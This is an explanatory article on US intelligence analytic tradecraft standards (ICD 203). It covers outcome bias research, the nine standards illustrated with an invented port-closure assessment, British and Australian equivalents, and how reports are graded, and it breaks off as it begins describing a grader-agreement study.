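# Analytic tradecraft standards: grading intelligence and policy analysis by its process

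## What are analytic tradecraft standards, and why grade analysis by how it was done?

Analytic tradecraft standards are written rules for how analysts should treat sources, argue their case and word their conclusions. Intelligence agencies train analysts on them and grade reports against them. The best-known set is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), an order from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Its nine standards cover topics such as sourcing, expressing uncertainty, alternative explanations and logic. Reviewers who apply them mostly examine how the analyst reached the conclusion, so they can grade a report before anyone knows whether its conclusion was right.

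Analysis is graded by how it was done mainly because luck affects whether its conclusions turn out to be right. Suppose an analyst tells a minister that an invasion has a 20% chance of happening this year. Nobody could have made a better estimate from the evidence, and the invasion then happens. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the invasion alone does not show that the analyst made a mistake. Another analyst may misread every source and still predict the right outcome. Policy advice is also hard to judge by its outcome. If a government takes advice to impose sanctions and the target country backs down, nobody can observe what that country would have done without them.

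Process-based evaluation means judging advice by how the adviser reached and argued it. Outcome-based evaluation means judging it by what happened afterwards.

### Outcome bias

Most people accept this distinction in principle but fail to apply it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The man lived in one version and died in another, and every student rated both, with other cases in between. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived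 and −0.05 when he died, even though the physician had the same information in both versions.

Across all matched pairs, students rated the successful version an average of 0.70 points higher than the failed one. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9.3%. They rated the two equally in the remaining pairs, but many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

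People judging a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew something more, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple money gambles. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the person choosing had no extra information. In one gamble, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the safe $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Knowing what the rejected option would have paid, which is almost never possible in policy, did not make the ratings fairer, because participants let that result affect their judgment too.

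Baron and Hershey's first experiment tested only 20 paid undergraduates, which is weak evidence for a general claim about human judgment. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, reached the conclusion in its title. The cause is less clear. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. In an experiment with 41 people, the weights that participants gave to each argument fitted that idea when a physician had chosen the surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about diagnostic tests.

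Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that when a judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable hint that something went wrong earlier. Their participants did not need the hint because they already had all the relevant information. Real reviewers rarely have that much, so it helps when written standards require analysts to describe sources, state assumptions and explain uncertainty. This leaves a record of what was knowable at the time, without which a reviewer has little to go on except the result.

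### Why outcomes teach slowly

Luck should average out over many judgments, so in principle an agency could ignore process and simply count how often each analyst is right. The trouble is the number of judgments this takes. Say one analyst is right 70% of the time and another 60%, a difference that any employer would care about. Suppose the agency wants a test with a 5% chance of announcing a difference between two equally good analysts (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgments needed from each analyst:

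$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The second bracket is the sum of the two analysts' variances, and the denominator is the square of the difference in their accuracy. An analyst who makes 20 judgments a year that can later be clearly scored as right or wrong would need almost 18 years to make 353. After 50 judgments each, the weaker analyst would still match or beat the stronger one about one time in six.

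The formula assumes that judgments are independent and equally hard, but real judgments usually aren't. An analyst covering a stable country will look better than one covering a civil war. Judgments about the same crisis also tend to be right or wrong together, which raises the number of judgments required. Having both analysts answer the same questions would usually lower that number. Scoring stated probabilities would usually lower it too, because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. The figure of 350 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

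Outcomes in intelligence work are also hard to interpret. The US National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) gives several reasons. Secrecy limits how openly agencies can examine their own record. If a government acts on a warning and prevents an attack, the analyst who gave the warning looks wrong. Public reputation is a poor guide too. The United States appeared surprised by the end of the Cold War, but its agencies had consistently warned of Soviet instability during the final year and had correctly predicted the coup attempt of August 1991. Hindsight bias also leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was.

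The same committee found that some experts learn well from outcomes. Meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They all get plenty of prompt, clear feedback. Parts of the Canadian intelligence community had begun to give their analysts similar feedback, and David Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, told the committee that simple training had significantly improved their performance. Outcome scoring can therefore work for short-range forecasts with clear answers. The case for process grading is strongest for judgments that resolve late, ambiguously or never, which include much strategic assessment.

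### Sherman Kent, Iraq and the 2004 act

The ideas behind the American standards are much older than the directive. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) trace them to Sherman Kent, often called the father of intelligence analysis, and his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. According to *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Kent saw intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action and considered usefulness to the decision-maker a key test of an assessment. Kent and Richards Heuer, who later wrote about the psychology of analysis, both assumed that analysts are as prone to bias as anyone else, so they argued that analysts should show their work and take active steps against their own errors.

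For half a century this remained professional advice, without the force of law. That changed because of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint assessment issued in the name of the whole intelligence community. It judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and within a year it was clear that the stockpiles did not exist.

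Two official inquiries examined the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it, and that the agencies had not properly explained their uncertainties to policymakers. It also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainties. A presidential commission on weapons intelligence, which reported in March 2005, criticized among other things the heavy reliance for the biological weapons claims on a single human source, codenamed Curveball, whose account turned out to be fabricated.

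These inquiries happened because the result was bad. Baron and Hershey had remarked years earlier that governments do not usually set up commissions to investigate decisions that turn out well. But most of the Senate committee's criticisms did not depend on the result. A reviewer with access to the underlying reports could have seen in October 2002 that the judgments went further than the evidence. If troops had found weapons, the analysis would have had the same faults, but probably nobody would have looked for them. Better tradecraft might not have produced the right answer, because a careful estimate might still have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons, though with much less confidence.

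In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act (IRTPA), which created the post of Director of National Intelligence, largely in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A Senate staff member who worked on the bill, quoted by Curlee and Feinberg, tied its rules on analytic integrity to the Iraq errors. Section 1019, codified as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), required the Director to assign a person or office to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in their tradecraft.

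The section also provides for regular reviews of reports. As worded in the U.S. Code (2015), a review should check whether analysts used all available sources, described the quality and reliability of those sources, expressed their uncertainties properly, separated intelligence from their own assumptions and included alternative analyses where appropriate. These checks read much like a list of the faults in the Iraq estimate, and most of them reappear among the nine standards of ICD 203.

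### Which version of ICD 203 is in force

J. M. McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, issued the first ICD 203 on 21 June 2007, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recorded in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. James Clapper, a later Director, signed a replacement on 2 January 2015. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), opens with two later technical amendments whose dates need careful reading.

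One amendment makes the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias, political pressure and poor tradecraft, head of a network of similar officials across the agencies. The date typed beside the signature, 21 January 2022, cannot be right, because the amendment cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022. The year may be a typo for 2023, though nothing in the directive confirms this. The other amendment, which is undated, requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. Congress ordered such training in a law of 23 December 2022, so the amendment very likely came after that. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, which would fit.

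As far as public records show, the version in force in October 2026 is the January 2015 text with these two amendments. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent list, shows no successor. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* also lists ICD 203, but this is weaker evidence because the page is archived and no longer updated. A notice on that page says intelligence community policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction", so a revision may follow. The best sign of continued use is recent Defense Intelligence Agency guidance on judging an army's will to fight, which directs analysts to follow ICD 203, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

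The law around the directive has changed more than the directive itself. In December 2025 Congress repealed the requirement that the Director brief its intelligence committees every year on the results of the report reviews. The U.S. Code still required the reviews themselves as of 30 May 2026. Under the 2022 training law, Congress still receives an annual report on complaints to the ombuds officials about breaches of the standards, but that law lapses in December 2027.

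### Who writes, reviews and reads an assessment

Analysts in the separate agencies write assessments that interpret raw reporting, known as finished intelligence. Each report goes through layers of review inside the agency before it goes out. The readers, whom ODNI calls customers, include the president, senior officials and military commanders. The most senior of them get the President's Daily Brief, a compilation of the most important items.

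American intelligence analysts assess but do not recommend policy. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former reviewer of the Daily Brief writes that finished intelligence describes what the evidence suggests and what risks may follow, and that decision-makers are free to dismiss it. This also makes it harder to grade analysis by outcomes, because a policy can fail when the assessment was wrong, when the policymaker ignored a correct assessment, or when the policy was a poor response to a correct assessment that everyone believed.

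Agencies and ODNI grade reports against the standards after publication, at two levels. Under the directive, the head of each agency runs a review programme with the standards as its core criteria, and reports on it every year to ODNI's Deputy Director for Mission Integration. The Deputy Director runs a second programme across all the agencies, choosing particular regions or subjects each year, and sends the agencies a common set of rating criteria. To separate graders from authors, IRTPA bars whoever is responsible for these community-wide reviews from direct involvement in producing any specific report. Reviewers also have to allow for the type of product, since ODNI wants the standards applied in a way that suits a report's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. For example, a two-paragraph crisis update need not discuss alternatives as fully as a national estimate.

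The official purpose of the grades is to improve training, and ODNI picks exemplary reports to use in it. The grades may affect analysts' careers too. In the 2022 law, Congress also told the heads of analysis to report on how their agencies weigh compliance with ICD 203 in performance evaluations, merit pay, bonuses and promotions.

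## What does each of the nine US standards require?

ICD 203 sets five broad standards: analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow the nine tradecraft standards. The first four are hard to check from a report alone. If an analyst ignored a source, for example, the finished text won't show it. The nine tradecraft standards mostly describe features that a reader can find on the page, and ODNI writes its rating criteria around them. They also leave analysts free to choose their methods. Neil Wiley, then chair of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces the national estimates, told a conference recorded in CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020) that the directive sets out what characteristics analysis should have rather than how to do it.

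An invented example makes the standards easier to follow. Suppose an analyst writes this about Marovia, a fictional country:

> Sources report that Marovia is preparing to close the port of Kessa. We assess with high confidence that the government is likely to do so because the president wants to punish foreign shipping companies. A closure could have serious consequences for the region.

It sounds professional, but it falls short on eight of the nine standards.

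### Standard 1: sources

Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. The port assessment's only description of its sourcing is "sources report", which could mean three ministers or one dock worker repeating a rumour, and the information could be a day or a year old. In the Iraq estimate, a clear description of the sourcing would have given readers a chance to notice how much the biological weapons claims depended on Curveball.

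ODNI's companion directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out the detailed rules. Analysts list their sources in numbered endnotes and add a *source descriptor*, a brief account of what affects the quality or credibility of that one source. It can cover the source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary is trying to deceive. A descriptor for the port might be "a harbour official with direct access, whose reports have proved accurate for two years". For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the original document and explain any substantial change. This makes it harder for a weak source to seem more reliable each time someone repeats its information.

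ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the sources as a group. It should identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments and show where sources support or contradict each other. Assessing sources together can reveal, for example, that nine of ten reports repeat the first and so are not independent evidence.

In a crisis an agency can send out a report without full sourcing, but it must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. Agencies remove sourcing information from reports they release to the public, so outsiders who grade a published version cannot fairly apply Standard 1. ODNI has since added a standard on citing publicly available information, ICS 206-01. The official in charge of open-source intelligence told GovCIO Media & Research (*IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*) that it was the first of several updates. The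 news site MeriTalk reported that ODNI gave as its reasons the growth of public and commercial data and the increasing usefulness of AI.

### Standard 2: likelihood and confidence

Analysts must state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that estimate. They should explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, name indicators, which are developments that would raise or lower it. For likelihood they must use one of two sets of terms:

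| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A report that mixes the two sets must include a disclaimer. Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a 20% chance can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The ranges also differ greatly in width. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, so a minister cannot tell whether the analyst means a 55% chance or an 80% chance.

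Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the analyst's grounds are for that estimate, such as the amount and quality of the evidence. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a thousand test tosses, an analyst can put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% with high confidence. The analyst might also estimate 50% for a stranger's untested coin, but with low confidence, because a run of ten heads would change the estimate.

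The second sentence of the port assessment combines a confidence level with a degree of likelihood. Some readers will take "high confidence" to mean that the closure is nearly certain, although "likely" allows up to a 45% chance that it won't happen. ICD 203 therefore bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. According to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request, the rule followed complaints from senior readers about confusing statements. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered the separation for NIC reports and the President's Daily Brief, and the 2015 directive applied it to every agency.

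ICD 203 lists things that confidence may depend on but does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The university paper, which covers information up to April 2019, found that most agencies agreed on the three labels but not on the criteria for them. All of them gave most weight to sourcing, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports.

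The paper also gives an example of why likelihood and confidence can't be treated as entirely separate. It says that judging that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then expressing low confidence in that judgment is nonsensical. Poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. A grader who checks only that the two statements are in different sentences would miss this error.

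### How readers understand the words

A standard vocabulary helps only if readers understand the words as analysts mean them. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all intelligence organizations chose standardized phrases over numbers after the Iraq war. Psychologists have tested whether such phrases work, using climate reports in the early experiments.

David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, in which "very likely" officially means a probability above 90%. Participants estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. They underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, also notes this pattern. A table translating words into numbers made little difference.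 In one of these studies, participants opened the table only about one time in eight, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019).

Wintle and colleagues then tested the ICD 203 scale itself on 924 members of the public. Each participant read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant. One group saw only the words. A second group could click a link to the official table, and a third could hover over the term to see its range. The last group read the range in brackets after the term.

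The main measure was the overlap between the participant's range, from $L_e$ to $U_e$, and the official range, from $L_s$ to $U_s$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_e, U_s) - \max(L_e, L_s)}{\max(U_e, U_s) - \min(L_e, L_s)} \times 100$$

This measure penalizes readers for being more precise than the scale. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% scores only 15/25, or 60%, even though that whole range lies inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed the data using the share of the participant's own range that lies inside the official one, which gives the same reader 100%.

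| What participants saw | Original overlap | Re-analysed overlap | Best estimates inside the official range (original analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The overlap scores are higher under the fairer measure, but the pattern is the same. Current intelligence practice is closest to the second row, since readers have access to a table but must look it up. Only 47% of the participants with the link ever clicked it. Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely" in every format, perhaps because negative wording draws attention to the event not happening.

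The participants were ordinary people, over half of them Australian, reading isolated sentences. Officials who see the terms every day may learn them. But experience may not solve the problem, because weather forecasters, who are trained to match phrases to numbers, still vary their interpretations with context as much as other people do. The experiments also measured how people understood the words, not what they would have decided.

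One possible remedy is to fit the scale to the way people already use the phrases. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, matched each of eight phrases. They built a scale from the ratings and tested it on 27 British analysts, whose understanding of the phrases fitted it better than the official American or British scales. But because people read extreme phrases as less extreme than intended, such a scale may have no phrase for a 2% chance of an attack. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for such cases.

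A simpler remedy is to give probabilities only as numbers. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), 1,202 people read a forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians, with the probability given in words, as a range of numbers, or as both. Readers understood the numbers better than the words, and adding words to the numbers did not help further. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities also convey implicit recommendations, and convey them more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers do the opposite. This is a problem for analysts who are supposed to stay out of policy.

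Agencies usually object that numbers look more exact than the evidence allows. Analysts can mostly avoid this problem by giving a range, such as 60–75%, and widening it when the evidence is poor. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers in its reports, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its head, Alan Barnes, reported that analysts resisted at first and then got used to it.

Putting the official range in brackets did best in the test of ICD 203, but readers may take "likely (55–80%)" as the analyst's own estimate for this event when it is only the official definition of "likely". The experiment could not show this problem. In addition, an estimate of 75–85% fits neither "likely" nor "very likely". Stating the analyst's own range avoids both problems. ICD 203 requires the phrases but does not prohibit adding such a range.

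### Standards 3 to 7: how the case is made

Standard 3 requires analysts to separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports the argument, while a judgment is a conclusion. In the port assessment, the clause "because the president wants to punish foreign shipping companies" could be information, an assumption or a judgment. It may come from an intercepted conversation, or the analyst may have guessed. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. This guards against the layering that Senate investigators found in the Iraq estimate.

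Under Standard 4, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternatives. ODNI considers this most important when uncertainty is high, the question is complex, or an unlikely event would have large effects. The port assessment leaves out even the obvious alternatives. Marovia might be bluffing to gain an advantage in negotiations, or preparing for a naval exercise that would stop traffic for a day. For each alternative, the analyst should discuss things like how likely it is, what it assumes or what it would mean for US interests, and should name signs that would make it more or less likely. Analysts can use a formal procedure such as analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares evidence with several explanations in a matrix, but the directive does not require one.

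Standard 5 concerns the reader's needs and says that analysts should explain the implications of their findings and any factors that affect opportunities for action. A report can be correct and well sourced but still useless to the official who receives it. For example, "serious consequences for the region" does not help someone who has to decide whether a neighbouring country will need emergency fuel. Explaining implications comes close to policy advice, so the broad standard of political independence also applies. An analyst can point out that rail deliveries would take a week to arrange but should not argue for arranging them.

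The sixth standard requires clear and logical argument. A report should put its main message first, support each judgment with evidence, be consistent, and acknowledge significant evidence on both sides. The port assessment puts its main judgment second. It also jumps from preparations to a closure without explaining why the government would carry out the plan. It includes no contrary evidence, and a grader cannot tell whether there was none or the analyst left it out.

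Standard 7 requires analysts to explain how a judgment relates to earlier ones. If an office wrote in April that a closure was unlikely and has since changed its mind, it should tell readers so and explain why. Otherwise they may miss the change or think that the two reports conflict. Analysts should also say when a judgment hasn't changed, because repeating it in a new report can look like fresh confirmation. ODNI warns against using boilerplate for these explanations. Analysts should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

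These standards overlap. Indicators appear in Standards 2, 3 and 4, and missing contrary evidence could count as a fault under Standard 4 or 6. One careless sentence can therefore lower an analyst's marks on several standards.

### Standard 8: "makes accurate judgments"

Under this heading, analysts should make the most accurate judgments possible "based on the information available and known information gaps". A sound judgment can therefore meet the standard even if it turns out to be wrong, while a lucky guess may not. This wording fits a system that grades process better than the heading itself does, since nobody can know on publication day whether a forecast is accurate.

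ODNI then adds two requirements that a grader can check straight away. Analysts should offer every judgment that would be useful to the reader and not avoid hard ones to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should also state their judgments clearly and precisely, addressing the likelihood, timing and nature of the event. Without these requirements, a timid analyst could do well on the other standards by describing sources carefully, listing alternatives and committing to nothing firmer than "We cannot rule out a closure", which is true of almost any port.

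This is in some tension with Standard 2, which requires analysts to state uncertainty in full, but they can do so without being evasive. "There is a roughly even chance that the port will close by 30 June" is a real judgment because it excludes both 20% and 80%, while "The port may close" is consistent with almost any probability.

The port assessment does give a likelihood ("likely"), but it has no date and does not define "close". The analyst can claim that the closure is yet to come if the port is still open in December, or claim to have been right if the government turns away one ship. ODNI notes that clear meaning "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available". The standard therefore makes it possible to score judgments against outcomes later, but the directive does not require anyone to do it.

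The phrase "most accurate judgments possible" could support a more demanding test, in which a grader asks whether the same evidence justified a better estimate, for example 40% instead of 70%. This would still test the analyst's process, but the grader would need the underlying reports, knowledge of the country and enough time to redo the analysis. A grader with only the finished text can check little more than whether the analyst gave a clear answer to the right question.

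### Standard 9 and the rewritten assessment

The last standard requires visual information where it would make the message clearer. CENTRA Technology's conference report traces it to 2014, when President Obama began receiving his intelligence briefings on an iPad. This is the only standard that the port assessment does not clearly fail. A three-sentence note does not need a map, although one showing other cargo routes might help.

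Here is a version, dated 3 June, that meets the standards. Its facts are also invented, because rewriting alone could not add evidence the analyst did not have.

> Marovia is likely to close the port of Kessa to all foreign cargo ships for at least a week, starting before 30 June. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because two independent sources show preparations, but neither reveals the president's intentions. A harbour official with direct access and a reliable record reported on 1 June that managers had told pilots to refuse foreign bookings after 15 June. Commercial satellite images from 2 June show patrol boats newly stationed at the harbour entrance. We assume that the president wants to force shipping companies to pay higher transit fees. If he has another motive, a deal on fees might not prevent a closure. The preparations are unlikely to be only a bluff to speed up the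 fee talks, although the port company is still selling berths for late June, which fits a bluff better. We will raise our estimate of the likelihood of a closure if the company stops those sales, and lower it if pilots accept foreign bookings again. Neighbouring Tovia receives 40% of its fuel through Kessa and has ten days of reserves. Rail deliveries could replace half of this supply but would take a week to arrange. In April we judged a closure unlikely, but we have changed our view because of the patrol boats and the order to the pilots.

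The likelihood and the confidence level are now in separate sentences. "Likely" and "unlikely" come from the same set of terms, and the two estimates are consistent, since a 65% chance of closure and a 30% chance of a bluff add up to less than 100%. A full report would also have endnotes. Anyone can check on 30 June whether the closure happened.

The new version is about five times as long, and an analyst writing a crisis update might keep only the first paragraph. The new version could also be wrong, since its wording implies a 20% to 45% chance that the port stays open.

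### British and Australian standards

Britain set up its system after the Butler Report of 2004, which examined the intelligence behind the Iraq war. In 2005 the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) to lead the analytical profession, which now has over 1,700 members, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The current Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, 2025) require assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. These eight headings cover most of what the US standards require, but some differences would affect grading.

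Britain requires judgments to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could in principle prove them wrong, and has no standard called accuracy. Each judgment should contain a hypothesis, a probability expressed in words and a timeframe. "Falsifiability" is a better name than "accuracy" for most of what Standard 8 can test. The first port assessment would fail the British standard because it has no timeframe.

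British analysts must also keep a fully referenced version of each report for audit. They should evaluate alternative hypotheses and record this work in the audit trail, whereas American analysts should put the alternatives in the report itself. A British report could therefore leave out the possible bluff at Kessa and still comply. Leaving out alternatives makes reports shorter, but the minister may never learn about them, and graders need the audit trail as well as the report.

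The British system for rating confidence is more developed than the American one. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes how analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, using a common tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from. This system addresses the complaint in the American university paper that agencies use the same labels with different criteria, though PHIA does not present evidence that different analysts reach the same rating.

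Britain's probability yardstick has seven steps like the American scale, but the words and ranges differ. NATO uses a third scale with five steps. The same estimate can therefore need three different descriptions:

| Analyst's estimate | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | NATO (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | very unlikely | highly unlikely | unlikely |
| 42% | unlikely | realistic possibility | even chance |
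| 58% | likely | likely or probable | even chance |
| 85% | very likely | highly likely | likely |
| 92% | very likely | between two steps | highly likely |

The British ranges have gaps, for example between about 90% and about 95%, so some estimates have no matching phrase. "Unlikely" meant 15–20% in the older Defence Intelligence version of the scale that Ho and colleagues examined, but now means about 25–35%. PHIA bases the current terms on academic research into how readers understand them, but still uses words instead of numbers so that readers do not think the judgments are more precise than they are.

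Australia's Office of National Intelligence (ONI) has adapted much of the American framework with less prescriptive wording. Its approach differs most in what happens after publication. An ONI official told the 2020 conference that a biannual Key Judgments Review examines whether judgments still hold after a year, whether the report had an impact and whether anything came as a surprise. Each branch must also show how it met the core standards and defend its answers before a senior manager and a tradecraft team. The review assesses reports, not individual analysts.

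This combines a process check with an outcome check, which ICD 203 permits but does not require. The official acknowledged that the review takes time away from new work and that analysts may come to believe only a report's key judgments matter.

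## How are reports graded, and do graders agree?

American agencies were reviewing their own reports long before ICD 203. In the early 1970s the White House complained about the quality of analysis, and the Director of Central Intelligence, William Colby, responded by starting a systematic review programme, according to CIA's *Review of National Intelligence*. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good* (Riehle, 2025) dates a CIA Product Evaluation Staff to the 1980s. Reviews became compulsory after 2004.

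### Who does the grading

Each year, ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group grades a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders score each report separately and then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. The group explains which practices earned its exemplary reports their high scores. According to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), it has also handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards.

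The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has run its own programme since about 2008, with ordinary analysts as graders. Every six months its Product Evaluation Board picks reports at random and gives each one to two analysts from outside the author's division. DIA reports the scores only in aggregate. It encourages every analyst to serve as a grader at least once. Grading is probably good training, and outsiders have less reason to protect a colleague. But they may know little about the subject. An analyst who covers missile engines could see whether the Marovia port assessment discusses alternatives, but might not notice that the most plausible one is missing.

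These programmes vary in how active they are. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. The three centres kept their evaluation boards running at a reduced level through the COVID-19 pandemic. Cyber Command, which is not formally part of the intelligence community and had set up its board voluntarily, stopped grading reports in March 2020 and had not restarted three years later. No rule sets a minimum number or percentage of reports to grade, and the Pentagon blacked out how many each command had reviewed.

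A grading programme can depend heavily on one manager. Riehle, a US counterintelligence analyst for over 30 years, took charge of counterintelligence analysis for the Defense Department in 2011 and found a grading programme that produced little usable data. He rebuilt it on DIA's model and trained the graders to apply the scale the same way, but the programme did not last long after he left.

### The rating scale

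ODNI does not appear to have published the document its graders use. The best public description is a 2019 blog post by Tim van Gelder, a member of the SWARM Project, a University of Melbourne research team that has used the rating scale in its own studies. The graders' document, dated November 2015, is 26 pages long. For each of the nine standards, it gives a definition, brief instructions for each level, and about a page of notes. The levels are poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3), and a report has to meet specific conditions to reach each one. The notes include examples, things to watch out for, and an instruction not to mark writing style. Graders also write comments explaining their scores and enter everything in a database.

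Standard 8, on accurate judgments, uses the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned" instead of numbers. These labels describe only how the analyst stated a judgment. Even so, Riehle reports that ODNI normally leaves Standard 8 out of its grading because accuracy is so hard to determine.

### Published results

Officials say grades have risen. Robert Cardillo, then DIA's deputy director for analysis, wrote in 2010 that the agency's reports had steadily improved against the standards. Bishop makes the same claim about the whole intelligence community, but his source is a 2011 article. Neither Cardillo nor Bishop gives scores.

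A rise in grades would also be hard to interpret. Graders change from year to year, and a more lenient group would give higher scores to work of the same quality. Analysts may also have learned what graders reward. An agency could check for lenient grading by mixing some old reports, with the dates removed, into each year's sample.

ODNI has released a few figures, under a freedom-of-information request, on Standard 8, which it sometimes grades when an agency asks. In the 2015 financial year, according to Riehle, 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. But 45% of all judgments were "unclear". If graders could test only the clear ones, the accuracy figures leave out a large share of analysts' judgments.

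A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments claimed in a Cipher Brief opinion article that only a tiny percentage used the directive's probability framework. This is one person's recollection, but no published score for Standard 2 contradicts it.

### An experiment with 15 graders

Grades are of little use if they depend mostly on the grader. Before 2017, nobody had published a study of whether graders using ODNI's scale agree. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) reports the first careful test, funded by the intelligence community's research agency.

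Fifteen raters graded 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. All had experience of marking essays and either had or were studying for a research degree in the arts or humanities. Members of the public, junior analysts and platform developers had written the reports while testing an online platform for group reasoning. Each problem came with all the information needed to solve it.

During two hours of training, the raters read the scale, graded practice reports in groups of three, compared results and settled disagreements about what the criteria meant. They then worked alone for the rest of the four days, each reading the 64 reports in a different random order. They scored each report on eight of the nine standards and added the scores. They left out the ninth because the problems were invented and had no earlier judgments to compare against.

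The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports:

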